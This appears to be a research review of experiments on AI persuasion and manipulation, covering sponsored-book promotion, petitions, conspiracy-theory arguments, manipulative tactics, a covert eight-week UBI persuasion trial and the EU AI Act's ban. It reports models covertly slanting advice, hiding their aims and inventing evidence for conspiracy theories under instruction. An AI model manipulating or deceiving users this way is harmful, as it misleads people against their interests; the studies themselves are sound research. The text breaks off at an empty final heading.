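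Tadepalli goes further and argues that the effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world, because there is no evidence of AI persuasion there. But the absence of visible effects is weak evidence. If 3% of voters had a conversation that moved them by 10 points, average opinion would shift by 0.3 points, which is too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

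## Experiments on choices and on manipulation

Several experiments besides the one on donations record what people choose, sign or pay for after talking to an AI. One of them shows the effect of the AI's promotion unusually clearly.

### Books sponsored at random

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used a search page. The rest chatted with one of five models (including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) that searched the catalogue for them. Software randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored.

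The sponsored books were on average as appealing as the others, whereas Amazon's links mostly led to products that the same customers wanted anyway. If promotion had no effect, people would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time, so anything above 20% is the effect of promotion. Dividing that excess by the total percentage of choices that were sponsored books gives the causal share.

| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose one | Causal share | Detection score |
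|---|---|---|---|
| At the top of search results | 22.4% | 11% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 25% | 3.6% |
| Actively promoted by the chatbot | 61.2% | 67% | 17.9% |
| Promoted, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 64% | 35.1% |
| Promoted, with instructions to hide the intent | 40.7% | 51% | 9.5% |

The result for search could be due to chance. When the chatbot actively promoted the books, about two thirds of the sponsored choices would not have happened without the promotion.

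Salvi and colleagues tested labels and hidden intent in February 2026, with different participants from those who saw the other versions in January. Comparisons between the two months are therefore not randomized, but the comparison with 20% is, because the software chose the sponsored books at random in both months. The labels seem to have reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from no reduction to a reduction of about 12 points.

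The detection score in the table is the share of the books participants named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias count as zero. Only 22% of participants noticed any bias when the chatbot promoted books without a label, and only 15% did when it hid its intent. Those who noticed usually named the right books.

The models promoted sponsored books partly by neglecting the others. Under open promotion, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one and attached far more caveats to unsponsored books. Users chose sponsored books most often in conversations where this difference in caveats was large. But the models' tactics depended on what users wrote, so the caveats may not have caused those choices.

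A real advertiser would promote books to the readers most likely to want them. That might sell more books, but nobody would know how many of those books people would have chosen anyway. A shop could keep measuring the effect by still choosing the promoted products at random for a small share of customers.

### A book or a dollar

Choosing a free book costs nothing, so Salvi and colleagues then let participants swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no detectable difference between the conditions. The researchers infer that the models had really convinced participants, because people talked into a book they didn't want would have taken the dollar.

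The test is not sensitive enough to show that. Active promotion redirected about 41% of people to a sponsored book. If those people were 10 percentage points less likely to keep their book, the rate for the whole group would fall by only 4 points, which an experiment with about 400 people per group would probably miss. Most participants in every condition preferred a dollar to a book, although the books cost $7.40 on average. Few participants can have been strongly attached to their choice, whether or not a chatbot had influenced it.

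Participants then learned which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and could decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three conditions with active promotion, by 3.2 points when the chatbot had only listed sponsored books first, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points after search. Only about a third had kept their book at first, so a fall of 5 points means roughly one in seven of them changed their mind.

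### A chatbot trial at an online retailer

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials that measured real purchases rather than choices in a survey. The trials involved millions of users and products on a large cross-border shopping platform. The platform added generative AI to seven parts of its business, and the effects on sales ranged from none detectable to an increase of 16.3%. The largest increase came from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase. According to Columbia Business School, the chatbot also raised the conversion rate, the share of browsing that ended in a purchase, by 21.7%.

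A 16.3% increase means that about 14% of the sales made with the chatbot depended on it. If both percentages describe the same shoppers, the number of purchases rose more than revenue did, so the average purchase became about 4% smaller. Amazon's comparison, in which users of its assistant place larger orders than non-users, could not reveal such a decrease.

The comparison in this trial was customer service without AI. Fang and colleagues found that the gains depended on how much the AI added to what the platform already did, so a shop whose staff answer questions quickly would probably gain less.

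### Signing petitions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate page, entered their name and email address and submitted the form. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points among 8,000 participants in September 2025, and by 19.7 points among 9,950 in March 2026.

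The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but they increased signing mainly among people who did. An experiment that measured only opinions would have missed most of this influence, because many of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed but needed prompting to sign.

The lack of correlation between the AI's effects on opinions and on signing is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the researchers compared only 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment and eight in the second. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. Comparing the instruction to present facts about the issue with other instructions is more informative because the researchers assigned it at random. In the first experiment, it raised support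 for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it was no better at producing signatures.

The March experiment tested eight strategies. Some models gave facts, while others stirred up moral outrage, asked people to imagine regretting not signing, or led them through a series of growing commitments. The models also had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. All eight strategies increased signing, by 16 to 24 points. The effect sizes do not show whether people signed because they had heard a good reason or because the AI had made them feel guilty.

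### Process and outcome

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish between harm in the process of manipulation and harm in its outcome. In their view, the process wrongs a person by undermining their reasoning, even if the attempt fails. The outcome is harmful if the manipulation leads the person to believe or do something against their own interests.

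A researcher can look for a harmful process by reading the AI's messages, but establishing a harmful outcome is harder because it requires estimating what would have happened without the AI's influence.

### A causal test in European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act combines the two ideas by prohibiting AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to "take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". The decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban covers both systems that distort behaviour in this way and systems that only aim to.

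The phrase about decisions refers to what people would "otherwise" have decided, but "otherwise" is not defined. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 refer in one place to what people would have done without the manipulative technique, and in another to what they would have done without the interaction with the AI. The two comparisons give similar results in the book experiment. Active promotion added 34 points compared with the same chatbot without a sales pitch, and 39 points compared with a search page.

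Comparing deceptive advice with no advice could give a very different result from comparing it with honest advice if the assistant is persuasive even when honest. In an invented example, 10% of people buy an insurance policy without advice, 25% buy it after honest advice from an assistant, and 30% buy it after deceptive advice. The deceptive advice raises the purchase rate by 20 percentage points compared with no advice, but only 5 of those points are due to the deception. The comparison with honest advice seems closer to the purpose of the law, since under Recital 29 of the Act, lawful and legitimate advertising is not in itself manipulative.

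The European Commission asks for a "plausible" causal link and suggests taking guidance from consumer law, under which a practice need only be likely to change an average consumer's decision. The company need not have intended any harm. A regulator would not have to show what any particular customer would have done, which no experiment can establish. Randomised trials are therefore useful evidence, because they estimate average effects.

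The prohibition took effect in February 2025. About a year later, no authority had announced any action under it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so no case showed which comparison a regulator would use.

### Manipulative cues and their effects

Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested both process and outcome with the company's own Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an initial view, such as how to divide an investment between a safe fund and a risky one. Researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

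- One group talked to an AI that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- Another talked to an AI with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive them or invent information.
- The control group read cards whose arguments also favoured one side.

Afterwards, participants could act on their views. In the policy experiments, they could say they were willing to sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and stake a smaller bonus on their chosen investments. In health, they could ask for a consultation and spend part of a bonus on a trial of a food supplement. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, but participants believed they were risking real money.

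To measure the process, another AI checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. The AI instructed to manipulate used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies. The AI given a goal but no instructions to manipulate still did so in 8.8%.

The table compares what the three groups then believed and did. "Manipulative AI" refers to the version with manipulative instructions.

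| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became surer of their view | Both AIs beat the cards | Both AIs beat the cards; manipulative AI did best | AI with only a goal did worse than the cards |
| Changed sides | Both AIs beat the cards | Both AIs beat the cards | Manipulative AI did best |
| Agreed to a petition or consultation | Both AIs beat the cards | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
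| Gave up or staked money | No detectable difference | Both AIs beat the cards | No detectable difference |

The comparison between the two AIs matters most for judging manipulation, because the gap between an AI and the cards also includes the effects of honest arguments and of having a conversation at all. In public policy, the manipulative AI used manipulative cues more than three times as often but was not detectably more effective on any of the four outcomes, though it did have an advantage in some of the finance and health results. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative cues does not consistently predict their success.

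The cues may still have an effect, because the AI judge checked only the policy conversations and failing to detect a difference does not rule out a small one. Within individual conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while disparaging other groups and encouraging participants to distrust their surroundings were associated with more. But an AI may resort to fear mainly when someone is already resisting, so these correlations could reflect differences between participants rather than effects of the tactics.

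Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States in nearly every comparison. The health results may partly reflect a stronger control condition. Its cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive and left less room for the AI to do better.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

An AI that leads someone to believe a falsehood has made them worse informed, whatever tactics it used. Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against it. In a separate check, 91% of the theories were rated false.

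The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the AI promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. With the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. On average, then, the AI was not clearly more persuasive when it argued for the truth, although very large changes of mind were more common when it argued against the theory.

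None of the experiments had a control group without a persuasive conversation. Costello and colleagues instead rely on earlier studies in which chats about unrelated subjects hardly changed such beliefs. Even if beliefs had drifted for some other reason, the gap of about 25 points between the two randomly assigned groups would still be due to what the AI argued.

In the third experiment, the researchers instructed the standard model to use only accurate arguments. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but promoting one now raised it by only 4.6. The share of clearly false claims in the promotional conversations fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

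Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker promotion largely to the model's refusals. In 15% of the promotional conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, and it often argued against it instead. But from their figures, weaker arguments seem to have mattered at least as much. When the model did argue for a theory, the effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of the earlier effect. Weaker arguments would then account for roughly 4 points of the total 7.3-point fall, and refusals for roughly 3. This split is approximate because the experiments used separately recruited participants, and the model may have refused to promote the least plausible theories.

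The fourth experiment allowed newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 23, 21 and 16 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points. A company can therefore build a model that resists instructions to promote such theories, though these results don't show which part of GPT-5.2's training made it resist.

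Participants also wrote social media posts about their theory before and after the conversation. When the AI argued against a theory, the share of participants who said they would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, but when the AI promoted one, that share rose by at most 9 points for any model. The AI could change private beliefs about equally in both directions, so people were apparently more reluctant to repeat a dubious theory in public than to believe it privately. The posts were never published, so the experiment measured only what people intended to share.

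### False claims

False claims are the easiest sign of manipulation to check, but an unreliable one. In the book experiment, the models persuaded people by describing the books unevenly, and rarely invented facts about a sponsored book. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, 41% of Claude's claims in favour of the theories were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's, yet Claude's effect was larger.

An AI can also mislead with true statements. For example, it might mention that a government once ran a secret medical experiment but leave out all the evidence against a supposed new one. Each sentence may pass a fact-check even though the conclusion is false. In the first two conspiracy experiments, the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which the AI promoted a conspiracy theory still raised belief in it by about 11 points.

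The European Commission suggests that an AI that occasionally gets facts wrong may not be using deceptive techniques, particularly if its provider has warned users and taken precautions. Counting false claims cannot distinguish such an AI from one instructed to deceive.

### Concealed aims

A concealed aim is easier for a regulator to prove, because it may be written in the AI's instructions. In the book experiment, disclosure labels had at most a modest effect, though they should have greatly weakened the promotion if it worked because it was concealed. Many people still failed to identify the promoted books. They may not have connected the label with the chatbot's arguments. Telling the models to hide their intent made them less persuasive, probably because they toned down the sales pitch.

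Concealment is also too broad a criterion for manipulation on its own. A chatbot that encourages people to wear seat belts might not mention its aim but still give them accurate reasons. Disclosure does not rule out manipulation, since Recital 29 includes techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist.

### Harm to the person's interests

Article 5 requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, but experimenters cannot ethically cause serious harm, so they rely on substitutes. The book experiment found no sign that sponsored choices left people worse off. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, though people may still have got a book that suited them less. A company that promoted whatever earned it the most money could do more damage with the same sales pitch.

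Harm to the person's interests also cannot define manipulation by itself. Someone can make a bad investment after hearing honest advice, and a doctor's chatbot could frighten a patient into taking a medicine that helps, which would be manipulative despite the good outcome.

### Regret once informed

Another approach is to tell people how an AI influenced them and see whether they stand by their decision. This lets them judge their own interests. After open promotion of books, the share who kept their choice fell by about 5 points when people knew about the influence, so most of those who had kept their book stood by it.

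But Salvi and colleagues described their experiment to participants as a study of manipulation by AI, which may have made some people resent a choice they would otherwise have been happy with. The fall was just as large among people who had seen warnings and labels throughout, which suggests that the description mattered as well as the new information. A fairer test would tell a random half of the participants only which books were sponsored and give the other half the full description.

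The conspiracy experiments raise the same problem. In the first experiment, participants who had talked to the promoting AI later had a second conversation that corrected its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. If the correction had only removed the AI's influence, belief should have returned to about that level. The second conversation must also have persuaded people that the theory was wrong, so the size of the reversal does not measure how much they regretted being misled.

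Before the correction, people had little idea that anything was wrong. In the first experiment, they rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative, more collaborative and stronger in its arguments than the AI that argued against such theories. A company that judged its assistant by user ratings could therefore mistake successful manipulation for good service.

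## Field experiments in everyday use

A company that wanted its assistant to change people's opinions in everyday use would have to wait for them to bring up a relevant topic, whereas survey experiments assign one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured how much difference this makes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026. For eight weeks, an assistant they built discreetly argued against some users' views on universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone.

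### An assistant with a hidden instruction

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them enrolled. The assistant could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another assistant could import a summary of the information that assistant had about them.

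For the first four weeks, everyone could get used to the assistant, and the researchers paid them to complete tasks with it, such as planning a trip. Familiarity might make an assistant more persuasive, and trust in this one did rise slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for the next eight weeks:

- The stealth group (1,422 people) used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on UBI.
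- The control group (1,106 people) used the unmodified assistant.
- The overt group (632 people) also used the unmodified assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

Under the hidden instruction, the assistant was to look out for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. It was to add one or two sentences for or against UBI only when the topic fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation. Another AI model checked these additions, and the software deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced. Participants in every group earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

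In the final survey, participants answered three questions about UBI before and after a conversation. The overt group had its persuasive conversation, while the others chatted about autumn. About 81% of each group took this survey, so uneven drop-out is unlikely to have distorted the results. The trial's field experiment and ordinary survey experiment covered the same issue and population, so differences in these cannot explain the gap between their results.

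### How often the subject came up

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter UBI at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. So they added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested conversations about money and the economy on its home page. They made these changes for all three groups, so the comparison remained fair.

By the end, 60% of the stealth group had come across at least one mention of UBI. These mentions appeared in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. The researchers estimate that reaching as many people without the changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

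Reach would probably be lower for most other political issues. The researchers chose UBI partly because it relates to everyday concerns. On their platform, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

The assistant sometimes mentioned UBI but hedged instead of arguing a side. Before the final survey opened, only 44% of the stealth group had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued the intended side. Arguments against UBI were harder to work into a conversation than arguments for it, and often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits.

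### The effect on opinions

The table compares the two kinds of persuasion, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row treats support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote and shows how many more people ended up on the side the assistant argued for.

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
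| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in the hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (17 to 25) |

The stealth effect of 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat estimate, so it includes people with whom the assistant never raised UBI. With a standard error of 0.018, it is barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would give about 0.05. They also asked one of the three questions in seven weekly surveys during the trial, and detected no effect in any week and no clear upward trend.

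The effect was small compared with that of an overt conversation. But the interval for the hypothetical vote extends to 3.7 points, so the trial does not rule out an effect large enough to decide a close election.

### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

One explanation for the small effect is that many people in the stealth group never received the message. The researchers tested this with an instrumental-variable calculation they had planned in advance. The instrument is assignment to the stealth group, and the exposure is having at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment raised the share who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points. This is the first stage, and the Wald ratio is

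0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This is the LATE for people who encountered the arguments because of the hidden instruction. Its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.14.

If rarity explained the whole gap, those people would have moved about as much as people who had an overt conversation, and the ITT would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD, about five times the actual figure. Limited reach therefore explains roughly a factor of two in the tenfold gap between stealth and overt persuasion, and the other factor of five arises because the arguments had less effect on the people they reached. Even the top of the interval is less than half the overt effect.

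A forecast made by multiplying the effect found in survey experiments by the share of users who encounter a covert message would therefore be too high, by a factor of about five in this case.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats exposure as yes or no, but some people encountered the arguments many times. Participants in the stealth group who had any such conversation had 2.7 on average. The 0.07 SD is therefore the combined effect of all their exposure over eight weeks, not the effect of a single conversation. Assignment added about 1.2 of these conversations per participant, so if each had the same effect, that effect would be about 0.034 / 1.2 ≈ 0.03 SD.

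The yes-or-no coding also counts people who encountered only hedged mentions as unexposed. If those mentions moved opinions in the intended direction, the ratio includes their effect and overstates the effect of the clearer arguments. Dividing by the 60% who encountered any mention gives 0.057 SD instead.

The exclusion restriction may also fail, because the hidden instruction described the assistant as a proponent or opponent of UBI, which may have changed its answers about poverty or taxes even when it never named the policy. If those answers also moved people in the intended direction, the ratio is again too high, and the true effect of the arguments is even further below 0.36 SD.

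An error in the other direction is possible, because a hedged argument against UBI might have made someone like the policy more. But it is hardly credible that this hid an effect of 0.36 SD, because the hedged mentions would have had to move people the wrong way by roughly a full standard deviation.

Monotonicity is not a serious concern. Fewer than 1% of people in the other two groups had a conversation in which the assistant argued against their view, so the instruction could have reduced exposure for almost nobody.

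### Short mentions and fading effects

The stealth arguments may have had so little effect partly because they were short, but brevity alone seems unlikely to explain a fivefold difference, unless arguments are less persuasive when split across conversations. The assistant's sentences about UBI came to a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Someone who had 2.7 stealth conversations would have read about 150 words on the subject, not much less than 212.

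Timing probably matters too. People in the overt group answered the questions right after their conversation, while someone in the stealth group might have read about UBI weeks before answering. In the British survey experiments of 2025, less than half of the immediate effect remained after a month.

Velez and colleagues looked separately at the 24% of respondents whose conversations had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey. In this group, the ITT was 0.099 SD and the LATE was 0.14 SD, about two fifths of the overt effect. When they extended the window to seven days, the LATE fell to 0.087 SD.

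The researchers warn against reading these figures as causal, because people's own behaviour determined their subgroup. The hidden instruction did not change how many openings arose, so comparing stealth users with others in the same subgroup is probably reasonably fair. Whether recency caused the larger effect is less clear, since people who had just been discussing money may differ from the rest in other ways.

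If the arguments worked, people who encountered more of them should have changed their opinions more. Comparing people by how many arguments they actually encountered would reintroduce confounding, because people who often discuss economics may hold firmer views about it. The researchers instead replayed conversations from before the trial with the hidden instruction switched on and counted how often the assistant would have raised UBI. The third of participants with the highest counts later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but the effect on their opinions was no larger.

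This is only weak evidence that repetition doesn't help. At 0.03 SD per conversation, the extra 1.1 conversations would have added about 0.03 SD to the effect. By a standard calculation, the margin of error when comparing one third of the sample with another is around 0.09 SD, so the trial could easily have missed an increase that small.

### Covert slant on a topic people are discussing

A hidden instruction can have a larger effect when the user is already discussing the topic. Before the main trial, Velez and colleagues paid the same participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a randomly chosen half, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, leave out the harms and steer web searches towards favourable sources. For the other half, it gave a balanced account.

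The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, and after nine weeks it was no longer detectable. People became less likely to agree that heavy social media use harms young people or that scientists consider social media harmful. Their views on banning it for under-16s did not detectably change.

The researchers had not registered this experiment in advance, and it differs from the UBI trial in more than one way. The assistant argued at greater length, and the payment ensured that the subject came up. It is still probably a better guide to what happens when someone asks a slanted assistant directly about a topic. The result also supports the view that the models could persuade people covertly, and that the effect on UBI opinions was small largely because the models could say so little about UBI.

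### What users noticed

The hidden instruction affected people's opinion of the assistant more than their opinion of UBI. People in the stealth group were 0.13 SD more inclined than the control group to say the assistant was trying to persuade them, 0.12 SD more inclined to call it biased, and 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were barely statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

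The two groups sent about the same number of messages, but this does not show that users would have stayed, because the researchers paid them to have ten conversations a week. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material, so they were probably more alert to it than ordinary users.

A company whose assistant argued more forcefully would risk more suspicion. People who had the overt conversation rated it 1.28 SD more biased than the control group rated its chat about autumn. The researchers also used the overt instruction to generate replies to some users' opening messages. A model trained to predict user preferences scored these replies 0.41 SD lower than the stealth replies to the same messages.

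### What a real company could do

Velez and colleagues say persuasion was probably easier in the trial than it would be in practice, because few Americans have firm views on UBI and politicians from different parties have supported similar ideas. The payments and the economic prompts also created more opportunities for persuasion. The researchers would expect a smaller effect on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election.

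Other features of the experiment probably made it harder for the assistant to change users' views. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and did not make the assistant rely on biased sources. They did not train the models to be more persuasive, as a company could. Four weeks is also a short time to build trust, and some people have used the same commercial assistant for years.

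A company could also slant its assistant's answers on many subjects instead of one. That would give it more chances to influence users, but outsiders could detect the slant more easily by asking the assistant the same questions over time and comparing its answers.

The researchers planned a second survey for four weeks after the trial but dropped it because the stealth effect was so small, so the trial cannot show whether eight weeks of small effects last longer than a single large one.

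### Unpaid conversations on Reddit

Participants in the UBI trial were paid to use the assistant. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tested whether chatbots could change the behaviour of unpaid participants. They worked with moderators of seven Reddit communities and contacted 7,393 users who had had an insulting or aggressive comment removed, inviting them to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour online. Of these, 893 (12%) agreed.

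The researchers then randomly assigned 340 of these volunteers to a control group that had no conversation and the rest to one of five chatbots. Some chatbots told stories or explained the community's rules, while others asked more general questions, such as whether the person had ever done something online they weren't proud of. Software rated how toxic each participant's comments were in the four weeks before and after the removal.

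None of the chatbots had a detectable effect on how toxic people's comments were, how often moderators removed them or how much people posted. But the trial could have missed a modest improvement. The data from its larger second wave are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.13 SD in average toxicity to a rise of about 0.22 SD. The chance of having another comment removed was around 60% in the control group, and the chatbots could have lowered or raised it by up to about 8 percentage points.

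People who reflected on their behaviour while talking to the chatbot did not improve detectably more than those who didn't. About a third of the conversations in the second wave included some self-reflection, and one participant called the exchange "cathartic". Foote and colleagues suggest that some of the people who reflected may have wanted to make a good impression, and that others may have been sincere but unable to change. People with a history of more toxic comments were also more likely to be hostile to the chatbot, so the most promising conversations may have been with people who had little to improve.

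The result contrasts with *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, in which a few minutes of conversation greatly increased the number of people who signed a petition. But signing a petition takes a moment, while the Reddit users would have had to restrain themselves in every argument for a month. The Reddit trial also used GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4, so current models might do better.

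### Repeated conversations

Some influence comes from how an assistant behaves, whatever the topic. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, some versions of a model simulated emotion and talked about themselves. By the end, people assigned to those versions believed more strongly that AI systems really are conscious, by 4.9 points out of 100 compared with people who used colder versions. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious.

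In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had only one conversation, and the difference a month later was 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. This suggests that repetition matters, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, and a single conversation may have had an effect that faded before the final survey.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) examined whether repeated conversations have more influence when the assistant knows more about the user. The researchers asked 992 people to discuss relationship problems with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. They randomly assigned each person to a version with no personal information, one given summaries of earlier sessions, or one given a profile based on a long questionnaire.

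After the first session, people with either personalised version were 0.35 to 0.41 SD less willing to take the AI's advice than those with the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that an AI that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive. The memory version had nothing to remember on the first day, so the difference may have come from its instructions to personalise rather than from knowledge of the user. Willingness to take advice then rose in all three groups, fastest in the one with the questionnaire profile.

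People in all three groups also felt closer to the AI over the five days and rated it more competent and more useful. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure. This is plausible, but the trial randomised only the type of personalisation and everyone had AI conversations, so the evidence is a before-and-after comparison. The changes could also reflect the different topic each day, or people getting used to the questions.

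To test reliance directly, the researchers had the AI suggest unusual uses for a household item, some of them impossible. People with the personalised versions accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. This comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable evidence than the changes over time, and it shows no sign that personalisation made people less critical.

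Repeated use may also change whom people turn to for advice. In the same trial, people became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts, unless their AI had the questionnaire profile. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that after three weeks with an AI that frequently affirmed their views, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. If people consult an assistant about more of their decisions, it has more opportunities to influence them, so trials lasting a few weeks may underestimate its influence after years of use.

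### Two weeks without an assistant

The UBI trial compared two versions of an assistant, so it measured the effect of one hidden instruction, not of having an assistant. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomised access itself, assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of common AI services.

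The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with the shorter one, and people reported seeing others in person more often. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that during the break they asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. The counterfactual for ordinary use therefore includes those conversations, and an assistant's influence on a decision could come from replacing a friend's advice as well as from its own advice.

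The study did not measure political opinions or purchases. Another long trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 981 people for four weeks but also focused on outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. Researchers could add questions about beliefs to a trial like Zhao and colleagues', or ask participants to share their shopping records. This would directly estimate what regular users would believe and buy without an assistant, at least for a couple of weeks.

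They would also face the same practical problems. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, which excluded those who depend on it most. In the longer-break group, 14% of participants dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% in the other group. The results were similar after adjusting for this, but no adjustment can fully account for people who leave for unrecorded reasons. Of the 306 people assigned to the longer break, only 214 (70%) answered the final survey and apparently avoided AI throughout. The extension could detect ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but the researchers had to rely on participants to report using other assistants on their phones, and those who admitted it stood to lose an $80 bonus.

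## What usage records show and cannot show

Trials follow a few thousand volunteers, while AI companies hold records of conversations with hundreds of millions of people. These records are good evidence of how often people raise subjects on which an assistant could sway them, but much poorer evidence of whether it did.

### How often people talk to Claude about politics

Shortly before the November 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. The last figure is rough, because 0.01% of the sample is only about 25 conversations. Before the 2024 presidential election, Anthropic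 also found that less than 1% of conversations were about elections.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that political use of Claude rose steeply as the vote approached. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, around ten times the October figure. Most people wanted information, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help weighing the options or deciding. Few voters have a settled opinion of a judicial candidate, so these conversations probably offer the most scope for influence. An average over all conversations hides them.

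The figures also depend on what analysts count. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which used data Anthropic released for April and May 2026, found that about 0.5% of US conversations were about politics, roughly the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Anthropic's figure of 5.75% is more than ten times as high, probably in large part because Anthropic included conversations that touched on any of a wide range of social issues, while Free Systems counted only those mainly about politics.

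None of these figures measures the share of users who discuss a topic. If a user has 40 conversations a month and each has a 0.51% chance of being about elections, about 18% of users will have at least one such conversation. If the election conversations all come from enthusiasts who devote a tenth of their conversations to the subject, only about 5% of users will. In the stealth trial, universal basic income (UBI) came up in 3.4% of conversations, but 60% of the group had at least one conversation in which it came up over eight weeks.

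Browsing panels, such as the one Sensor Tower used to study Amazon shoppers, follow the same people over time, so researchers can use them to measure reach per person. Some also record a later purchase. But panels typically lack the conversation's text, and researchers still need an instrument to work out what the person would have done without the conversation.

### What an election result did to conversations

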